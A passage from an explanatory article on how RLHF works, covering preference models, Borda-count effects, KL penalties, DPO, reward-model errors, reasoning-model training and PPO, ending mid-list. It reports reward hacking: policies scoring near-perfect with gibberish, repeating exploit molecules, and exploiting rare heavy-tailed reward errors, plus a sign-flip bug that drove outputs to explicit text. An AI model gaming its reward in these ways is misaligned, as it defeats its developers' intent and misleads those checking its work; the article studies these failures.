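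To test the idea, the researchers built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small number of points for each move. People recruited online learned the rules, with points presented as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

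Regret predicted these choices better. Its average loss on held-out choices was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Reward functions fitted on the regret assumption produced a near-perfect policy more often than those fitted on summed reward when there were few labels, though both kinds always did when there were many.

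The gap is modest, and the participants had first been taught what everything in the game was worth. Regret is a sensible model of people's preferences only if they can recognise good play. Instructions may matter too. In 2017, contractors judging Atari clips were told to consider only what happened in the clip and not how the player had got into its situation, which amounts to asking them to judge by summed reward.

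The dispute mostly disappears for a single answer from an assistant. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both sequences start from the same situation, run to the end, and involve no chance in between. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for training language models can be derived from either assumption.

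The dispute returns when labellers judge part of a longer exchange, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. A clarifying question may be worth little in itself but put the conversation in a much better position. The same is true of the ten steps an agent might spend reading files before it changes anything. If people give credit for the better position, the fitted score would measure how good an action is compared with the best one available, rather than plain reward. Adding up such scores as if they were rewards counts the future twice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake.

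### Labellers who want different things

A single score also requires everyone's preferences to fit on one scale, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose three labellers rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

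Even without a cycle, the fitted scores can be surprising. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but that the reward model cannot see, such as the labeller's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average.

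Minimizing the loss makes the model's predicted win rate for each output, averaged over all its rivals, equal the output's actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the outputs with the highest average win rates get the highest scores.

An example from their proof shows what can go wrong. Ten labellers compare three answers. Answer A is worth 10 points to six of them and nothing to the other four. Answer B is worth 3 points to nine of them and 1 point to the tenth. Answer C is worth 2 points to everyone. Each labeller always picks the answer worth more to them.

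| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.03 | 6.0 |
| B | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% | 1.17 | 2.8 |
| C | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 0 | 2.0 |

A majority prefers answer A to each of the others, and A is worth the most on average. But B gets the highest score because it beats C so often. A policy trained on these scores would learn to give B.

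Collecting more comparisons would not help. Suppose one answer leaves half of users 3 points better off and the other half 1 point worse off than if it were left out. A second answer leaves half of them 1 point better off and the rest 3 points worse off. Users would split evenly on whether to include each answer, although the first does good on average and the second does harm. Distinguishing the two requires labels that record the strength of preferences, such as the sums of money in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

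Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Their votes would train the chatbot to leave out information that matters enormously to a minority. But the researchers acknowledge that counting how strongly people feel gives the most power to those with extreme preferences. Borda count also rewards tactical voting, in which a labeller misreports their preferences to shift the outcome.

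The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of outputs appears equally often, and real datasets are far from meeting either condition. A related result is that the fitted scores rank outputs by their average worth if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. Careless labelling of happy sentences is probably close to this case, but disagreement about whether an assistant should answer a dangerous question is not, because the variation is concentrated in the answers to that question.

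The researchers tested such a disagreement with Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. At first, a reward model could predict from the prompt which standard a label followed. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then trained reward models and used them to score 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer.

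The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of the pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The team also trained a version that gives each answer a spread of possible scores, which is wider where labels conflict. When they ranked answers by the bottom end of the spread, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The relabelling made the conflict much sharper than in the original data, and the team did not train a policy on these scores. Still, the experiment shows that averaging two standards into one score can hide a conflict that a spread of scores would reveal.

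### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend the single score by arguing that if a reward model puts all outputs in the right order, it doesn't matter whether a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-scored output. Someone who generates twenty answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same one however the scale is stretched.

"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" argues that the Bradley-Terry model is a sound choice but not a necessary one, and proposes a simpler method. An ordinary classifier looks at each answer separately and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's confidence that the answer won serves as the score. The paper compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models and reports that the classifier is an effective and more flexible alternative.

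The argument works less well for reinforcement learning, which raises the average score. If one way of answering earns 0 or 10 points with equal chances and another always earns 4, the risky way has the higher average, 5 against 4. Taking the square root of each score keeps the individual outputs in the same order but changes the averages to about 1.6 and 2, so the safe way now has the higher average. The size of the gaps between scores also determines how much a KL penalty of a given strength holds the policy back.

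The defence also assumes that a true order exists. That is plausible for one labeller choosing between happy sentences. When ten people want different things from an assistant, the order depends on the voting rule, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to using Borda count.

### Alternatives to one score

The most direct alternative is to keep several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and combine them explicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this requires knowing which standard each label followed. Anthropic's data include that information, but nobody records when two labellers understand "helpful" differently. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues for using both a single score learned from comparisons and several scores learned from marks. It proves that reducing a model's errors in predicting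 marks lowers the limit on its errors in judging comparisons. But extra marks did not help in the HelpSteer2 experiments, and someone still has to make the hardest decision, which is how much each score counts.

Other researchers keep one score but change how training treats each pair. The ordinary loss doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a wide one. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, worked on chatbots that play fictional characters, where quality is especially subjective. They required a larger gap between two replies' scores when the reward model, used as an ordinary language model, also gave the preferred reply a higher probability. Their reward model ranked replies 13% better than a standard Bradley-Terry model, though some of that gain may have come from extra training data that the method selects and rewrites. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* goes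 further by predicting a probability for each level of quality, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach.

A *general preference model* reads two answers together and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. Because it doesn't give each answer a separate score, it can represent a cycle. Sun and colleagues cite Munos and others, who argued in 2023 that the answer with the highest Bradley-Terry score may not be the one people prefer in direct comparisons. With no separate scores to maximise, Munos and others looked for a Nash equilibrium, an idea from game theory that here means a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy.

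In the example with ten labellers, that policy always gives answer A, which beats both of the others. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. This reflects the votes better than a single score does, but a user who strongly prefers one of the three answers will still usually get another. It also makes training more complicated, since every output has to be compared with another.

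The newest alternative is a judge model, which writes a critique before it chooses an answer. Wang and colleagues (2026) say that judge models are more accurate than models that only produce a number, and that they handle unfamiliar tasks better. If the critique is sound, it also lets a person see why an answer won. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with a correct verdict 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging 44%. These mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems, because there are few ways to reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

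Checking the critiques is difficult too. When asked directly whether a critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time on 49 hand-labelled examples. When it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critic, it was right 92% of the time. The judges still trained on a single number even with this check, the sum of the reward for a correct verdict and the bonus for a matching critique.

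## The KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point

A policy trained hard enough to raise its score from any reward model may start writing text that no person would write. The language experiments of 2019 and 2020 used the KL penalty to guard against this. The idea for the penalty came from a project on generating melodies.

### A music generator and its fixed copy

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to passages that repeated one note too often. The researchers then trained the network to increase a reward based on advice from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. They knew these rules left out most of what makes music good, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs.

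Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a fixed copy of the network and penalised the policy for moving away from it. The penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a system pursues a goal while staying close to some earlier behaviour. Earlier methods of this kind had measured the distance from the policy at the previous training step, or from a policy that picks every action equally often. Jaques and colleagues measured it from a model trained on real songs, so their penalty reflected what music sounds like.

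After training, almost no notes belonged to repetitive passages, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the fixed copy gave its notes a typical probability of 0.026, about what random choices among the 38 possible actions would have received.

The penalty worked less well in a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules. The model learned to score well by producing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add special penalties for both. Carbon is common in real molecules, so staying close to a model of real molecules probably did little to prevent the chains.

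### Judging only the mood

Ziegler and colleagues took over this penalty for GPT-2. Instead of training on the reward model's score $r$ alone, they trained on

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of reward points deducted for each nat by which the policy's log-probability for a text exceeds the reference model's. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a text, the deduction is $4.6\beta$. Texts that the policy is less likely to write get a bonus, but the average deduction over everything the policy writes is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

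Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the stylistic continuation task, it was also part of the task's definition, because the labellers' instructions did not mention whether a continuation made sense, so the penalty had to encourage that.

To show what happens without the KL penalty, the researchers trained a policy on the score of a program that rates how positive a product review is. The policy answered every excerpt with nearly the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program gave this a 99.97% probability of being positive. Rewarding the policy for keeping its output unpredictable, without tying it to GPT-2, produced different gibberish, so the policy needed to stay close to a model of ordinary English.

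Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore chose a distance and let $\beta$ adjust during training:

$$e=\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

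If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the excess is 50%. The rule caps the excess it uses at 20%, so it raises $\beta$ by 2%. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. A divergence of 10 nats over 24 tokens makes a typical token about one and a half times as probable as before. For summaries, the team fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

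A bug then showed that the penalty can keep text natural even when the reward is wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to write what labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty, so the policy still had to stay close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt training, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

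The KL penalty kept the output fluent, but the content was as bad as possible. GPT-2 had learned from web pages and, for this task, from books, so it could easily produce explicit text.

In 2020 the reference model and the purpose of the penalty changed, but the formula stayed the same. Stiennon and colleagues first trained their model to imitate human-written summaries, and then measured distance from that model. They gave only two reasons for the penalty: to keep the output varied and to keep it similar to the reward model's training data. Their labellers judged whole summaries, including whether they were easy to read, so the reward model itself could now give nonsense low scores, and the penalty no longer had the purpose specific to the happy sentences.

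### The policy that training aims for

The penalised reward has an exact best policy. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Putting this into the average penalised reward of any policy $\pi$ gives

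$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose that only three continuations of a sentence are possible:

| | Score | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
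|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Continuation B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Continuation C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average score | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| Distance from the reference model | | 0 | 0.30 nats | 1.06 nats |

At $\beta=1$ the policy writes B most often, although C has the higher score, because the reference model gives C a low probability. Halving $\beta$ makes C the most frequent output. With no penalty the policy would always write C, at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference model. When the penalty applies, a text that the reference model gives zero probability would never appear, whatever its score.

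The formula also shows how weak some of the early penalties were. The 2019 scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's texts. At the value used for Reddit posts, $\beta=0.03$, scoring one standard deviation higher therefore multiplies a summary's relative probability by $e^{1/0.03}$, or about 300 trillion. The best policy would be very far from GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues found in their tests with the review-rating program that policies were still well short of the best possible reward after the usual 2 million episodes, so short training helped the penalty keep the policy close to GPT-2.

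### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores also follow from the policy, and a developer can fit the policy to comparison labels directly. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of the winner $w$ and the loser $l$. Both are answers to the same prompt, so the unknown $\beta\log Z$ cancels, and the loss becomes

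$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}},\qquad d=\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\rho(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\rho(l)}.$$

The method works because comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores, so the unknown term cancels out. If the labels were marks out of ten, the term would remain.

The calculation needs four numbers per label, which are the log-probabilities of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $d$ is zero and each answer has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the winner's predicted chance rises only to 53%. To reach 73%, the policy has to make the winner about 22,000 times as probable relative to the loser as it was under the reference model. Lambert notes that $\beta$ explicitly sets the balance between fitting the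 preferences and staying close to the reference model in such methods. The 2019 team could instead adjust $\beta$ according to how far the policy had moved.

DPO does not sample text from the policy during training. Its loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. The lost probability may go to texts that no labeller has seen. In PPO training, the policy would generate such texts, and the KL penalty would lower their reward.

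DPO still relies on the KL penalty and the reference model, so its success is no evidence that assistants can do without them.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty not only prevents accidents but also keeps a language model's output varied. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best action, so without a penalty the best policy for a language model gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie. Better labels would not prevent this, because it would happen even with a perfect reward model. It may be fine for a robot that needs only one good way to do a backflip, but a story generator is useless if it always writes the same story.

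On their reading, the reference model is a *prior* that describes how plausible each text is before anyone asks for happy ones. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and combining the two with Bayes' rule gives the best policy. Halving $\beta$ squares this factor, which is like counting the same evidence twice. If the rule is that the model must never swear, the evidence is 0 for texts with swear words and 1 for all others. The updated model then never swears but otherwise writes as before.

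This separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Instead of training a new policy, a developer could approximate the same target by generating texts from the reference model and discarding bad ones. Korbak and colleagues also point to generative distributional control, which minimises a slightly different divergence. It isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning but gives comparable results. Because this method works, and maximising reward without the penalty ruins the text, they credit the success of RLHF to matching distributions.

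How much this matters depends on the task. They acknowledge that someone who asks for a summary or a translation may want only the best one, but reply that a model with a full range of answers can also indicate how sure it is. Their account doesn't tell a developer which $\beta$ to use, which is a serious gap because $\beta$ determines how much the evidence counts. It also doesn't explain why reward in Anthropic's experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

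### What a reference model can give an assistant

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with $\beta=0.02$ and measured its divergence from the model trained to imitate labellers' answers. Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 for its 2022 assistant, and its developers wrote that so small a penalty probably had little effect and might be unnecessary. The two coefficients are not directly comparable, because reward models differ in the scale of their scores, but Anthropic's penalty was small relative to its own reward scores. Even at a divergence of 100 nats, it subtracted only 0.1 points from the reward, a difference at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time.

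*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Gao and others had found that a penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance without improving true quality.

For an assistant, the reference model supplies fluent language and variety, along with the tone and format it learned from example answers. It doesn't distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones. Raising an answer's probability from one in a thousand to near certainty adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, whether the answer is the correct solution to a hard problem or a convincing lie. The penalty measures how typical an answer is, and typical answers from an imitation model include common misconceptions.

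Training on human feedback also made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension, even though the penalty kept it close to the reference model. Raising $\beta$ lowered the reward and did not restore all the test scores. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the training worked better. Evidently, the probabilities of answers to customers' prompts can change little on average while the model changes a lot on some other kind of task.

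### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The other reason for the penalty was to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined mathematically whether the penalty can do this. They treated the reward model's score as the sum of an output's true value and an error, and found that whether the penalty works depends on how often the reference model's outputs have very large errors.

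An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so one output in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that produces such an output once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average score by about 10 points or more, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.01 nats. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would require at least 50 nats.

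Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tails are heavy, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Such a policy is, on average, no more useful than that model. Heavy tails also make $Z$ infinite in the formula for the best policy, for every value of $\beta$, so no best policy exists.

Reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But independence is a demanding condition. It fails, for example, if a reward model overrates long answers and length also affects how useful an answer is. The researchers acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

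They tested two open reward models to see which theorem applies. A 7-billion-parameter model called Starling scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret, though still consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that would earn exceptional scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophe in these reward models, although light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors.

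Later rewards may be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are. An agent trained on the profit from its trades or the number of views of its posts would have such a reward. The 2019 rule for adjusting $\beta$ could be a poor choice there because it holds the distance constant. Kwa and colleagues think a policy with a fixed limit on that distance would probably gain more from making rare exploits more extreme than from giving better answers. Many reasoning models are trained on rewards with an upper limit, which removes the problem.

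### Reasoning models that drop the penalty

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers often train them by checking outcomes instead of using a reward model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes one such method. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model received a reward of 1 if its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer and −1 otherwise. The researchers removed the KL penalty because, they argued, such a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

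They did not report a test of removing the penalty. Their published comparison starts at 30% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and adds five other changes one at a time to reach 50%. They also kept a limit on how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. This keeps each update small, though the policy may still move far from its starting point over many updates.

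Dropping the penalty is less dangerous for mathematics problems than it was for happy sentences. The review-rating program gave gibberish a nearly perfect score, but gibberish rarely ends in the right answer to a mathematics problem. Many different solutions can also earn the highest reward, so the policy doesn't have to write the same text every time. Its output still lost variety quickly in early runs, and very long answers often contained gibberish or repeated words. DAPO addressed these problems by letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster and by changing how much long answers count.

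*UloRL* (2025) also removed the KL penalty when training models to write extremely long solutions. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) used DAPO's objective, which has no KL penalty, to train models that write, test and fix programs.

NVIDIA kept the penalty in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of unusually long training. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following. They argued that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to models that have had only basic text training. Their own model could already write coherent reasoning, which was worth preserving. Without a penalty, variety in the model's output collapsed early in training. The team helped prevent this with a small penalty, setting $\beta$ to 0.0001, and with DAPO's treatment of unlikely tokens.

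As training went on, the penalty became large compared with the rest of the objective, and learning slowed. In some runs, results on programming problems suddenly got worse. In response, the researchers several times replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. The model went on improving.

After such a reset, the penalty limits only how far the policy moves before the next reset, so the total distance from the original starting point can keep growing. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a reference model that changes during training, and describes this as standard practice in reinforcement learning. In a sense, this practice returns to the older control methods, which measured distance from a recent policy, and gives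 up Jaques and colleagues' idea of staying close to the original model. A moving reference model can make training steadier, but it can't preserve what the original model knew about music or English.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) still penalizes distance from the original model but measures it differently. The usual KL divergence averages over texts that the policy generates, so it adds little penalty when the policy stops generating texts that the reference model often produced. If a policy drops continuation A from the earlier example and keeps B and C in the same proportion to each other, its divergence is only 0.92 nats, even though A made up 60% of the reference model's output. The *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference model's texts instead, and in this case it is infinite. The paper proposes this and related measures to keep reasoning models from losing the variety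 of their solutions.

The two sides of this dispute trained different models for different lengths of time, so neither result refutes the other. Both based rewards on automatic checks of the model's answers. But an assistant trained on a reward model's scores for its essays still has the problem from 2019, because a strange essay may score highly.

### Estimating the distance

Some of the disagreement may come from how people compute the penalty. An exact calculation would have to cover every text the model could write, so training programs estimate the distance from the texts the policy has just produced. They add up a term for each token. Let $q$ be the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The two common estimates, K1 and K3, use the terms

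$$\text{K1}=-\log q,\qquad \text{K3}=q-1-\log q.$$

If the policy has doubled a token's probability, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If it has halved the probability, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31. Both estimates average out to the true KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and varies less from text to text, so many programmers prefer it.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate of the distance can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Changing the policy changes both the terms for each text and how often the policy writes that text, and a correct update has to account for both. Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as in 2019, accounts only for how often each text appears, while adding it to the training loss, as is usual with the GRPO algorithm, accounts only for the change in the terms.

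For K1, the change in the terms averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the right direction, while adding it to the loss produces noise but no penalty. K3 gives a biased direction in either place.

| Estimate | Place | Average direction of the update | Training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero, so no penalty | Often unstable |
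| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed partly or completely |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Shah and colleagues got these results by training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They then compared the two stable methods, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics tests, in relative terms, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. It scored 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

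Ziegler and colleagues put K1 in the reward, so their original method was correct. The version that spread with GRPO puts K3 in the loss, and it works tolerably because it happens to act like a forward KL penalty on each token. NVIDIA's study also used K3 in the loss, so its results may not apply to the 2019 method.

Even with the correct penalty, larger coefficients gave lower scores on these tasks. The penalty was more useful when training ran *asynchronously*, a common way to save time in which the policy learns from texts that an older version of it wrote. In tests where the texts came from 5 to 20 updates earlier, training without a penalty became unstable, and either of the two stable methods prevented this. The 2019 paper did not mention using the penalty to compensate for asynchronous training.

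### Agents and the situations they reach

The formula for the best policy can also describe agents. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole episodes, multiplying the probability of each sequence of steps under the reference agent by $e^{r/\beta}$. But this treats the whole sequence as the agent's choice. If a web search returns different results at different times, the formula would favour episodes with lucky results, even though no policy can control which results the search returns. Agents that depend on chance events may therefore only be able to approximate the behaviour the formula describes.

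In practice, a change in an agent's choices may be small in nats but large in its effects. Suppose the reference agent runs a script on a live database 1% of the time and on a test copy otherwise. A policy that uses the live database half the time diverges from the reference by 1.6 nats on that choice. If the policy also phrases its notes a little differently, at 0.01 nats per token over 5,000 tokens, that adds 50 nats. The change in wording therefore adds about thirty times as much to the penalty as the risk to the database. A penalty strict enough to prevent the risky choice will also block most useful learning.

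Laidlaw and others argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that training should limit changes in the situations a policy reaches. They track these changes with the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends in each situation. In the example, the new wording leaves the agent in much the same situations as before, but the risky choice puts it half the time in a situation that the reference agent rarely reached.

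They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. A situation that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as 1,000 in that average instead of 6.9. This matters because a KL penalty on situations would still let a policy exploit rare outputs with enormous scores, as Kwa and colleagues point out. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy that was 0.01 nats from the reference model has a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

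Laidlaw and others prove that optimising an imperfect reward with this penalty improves the true reward, provided the two rewards are correlated in the reference policy's behaviour. They tested the penalty in several simulated environments where reward hacking is known to occur, meaning that a policy raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In every environment, limiting changes in the situations the policy encounters gave better true performance than limiting changes in its actions. In some, they found it hard to set a penalty on actions that prevented hacking and still allowed real improvement.

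Nobody can list all the situations a policy reaches, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the policy's situations from the reference policy's, and estimates the divergence from that network's outputs. This is harder for an agent working on a company's computers than for one in a simulation, because two folders of files may differ in thousands of irrelevant ways and one important way, and the network has to learn which differences matter.

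When the task was to write happy sentences, it hardly mattered whether the penalty limited the model's actions or the situations they led to. A 24-token continuation affects nothing outside the text, so the final situation is the text itself, and limiting the text's probability limited both. When a model can change a live database, the same penalty still limits the text it writes but no longer limits the situations that text can lead to.

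## One prompt, one output, one score

The structure of an episode changed when the experiments moved from robots to language. Each movement a robot makes affects the situation it faces next, and in 2017 the reward model scored every moment. In 2019, the language model wrote one sentence in response to an excerpt and received one score, and the next excerpt was unrelated.

### From continuous play to a single sentence

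In the standard versions of several 2017 robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. A policy that earns reward at every step loses all later reward by falling, so it could learn from this rule to stay upright without any human feedback. Christiano and colleagues removed the early endings and penalized falling in the hidden true reward, so the policy had to learn from the labels that falling was bad. In Atari, they still reset each finished game but did not signal the reset to the policy, which made play one endless episode.

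Episodes in the stylistic continuation task were short and fixed in length. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the 2019 code, explains that the reward model produced a score after every token, but the program kept only the last score. Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards that arrive later. The 2019 code used a discount factor of 1, so the final score counted in full for the first token as well as the last.

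Only the KL penalty differed from token to token. In an example adapted from Hugging Face, the policy generates three tokens, whose log-probabilities have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 since training began. With a final score of 0.4 and $\beta=0.15$, the tokens receive rewards of 0.05, 0.006 and 0.305, and nearly all the information about quality is in the last reward.

Such a task is a *contextual bandit*, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler picks a machine and gets a payout, and the choice has no effect on the next round. The "context" is the prompt, which the model receives before it produces a response. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training in these terms, with a random customer prompt, one response and one reward.

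The whole continuation can count as one action, because each token changes the text in a completely predictable way and nothing outside the model reacts until the text is finished. This description fits a Reddit summary exactly, and an assistant's answer to a single question almost as well. One can also treat each token as a separate action, since it changes the text that the next token has to follow.

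### A fixed score for failing to stop

A rule from 2019 shows how closely the method fitted short outputs. Ziegler and colleagues wanted labellers to compare complete sentences, so they showed only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut each one off at that full stop. During training, any continuation without such a full stop got a fixed score of −1 regardless of its content, which was a moderate penalty on the team's normalized scale. The team called the rule a crude approximation to the end of a sentence. For summaries, the rule required a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

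Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used a later version of this rule when they reproduced the TL;DR experiment in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They had noticed that summaries from the released 2020 model always ended with an end-of-text token within 48 tokens. They suspected that the 2020 team had given a score of −1 to any summary without that token, and did the same.

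By then the rule had a different purpose. The reproduction's reward model learned only from the score it produced at the end-of-text token, so a summary without that token had no meaningful score. The rule also discouraged long summaries, which kept the comparison with human-written ones fair.

A fixed score of −1 for unfinished summaries discourages them only if finished summaries usually score higher. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but in one of their examples a finished summary from the imitation-trained model scored −3.4, so it would have scored higher under this rule if left unfinished. The rule would also suit an assistant poorly, because an assistant's answers have no natural length and a fixed limit would penalise a long program as much as rambling.

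### How PPO works

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, tested the algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games. It offered PPO as a simpler alternative to trust region policy optimization, which Christiano and colleagues had used for their robots. Besides the policy, PPO usually trains a *value network*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. In the TL;DR reproduction, this network started as a copy of the reward model, and training repeated five steps:

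1. The policy writes summaries of 512 posts, and the reward model scores them.
2. At each token, the value network predicts the total reward still to come, given the text so far.
3. The program calculates each token's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the prediction.
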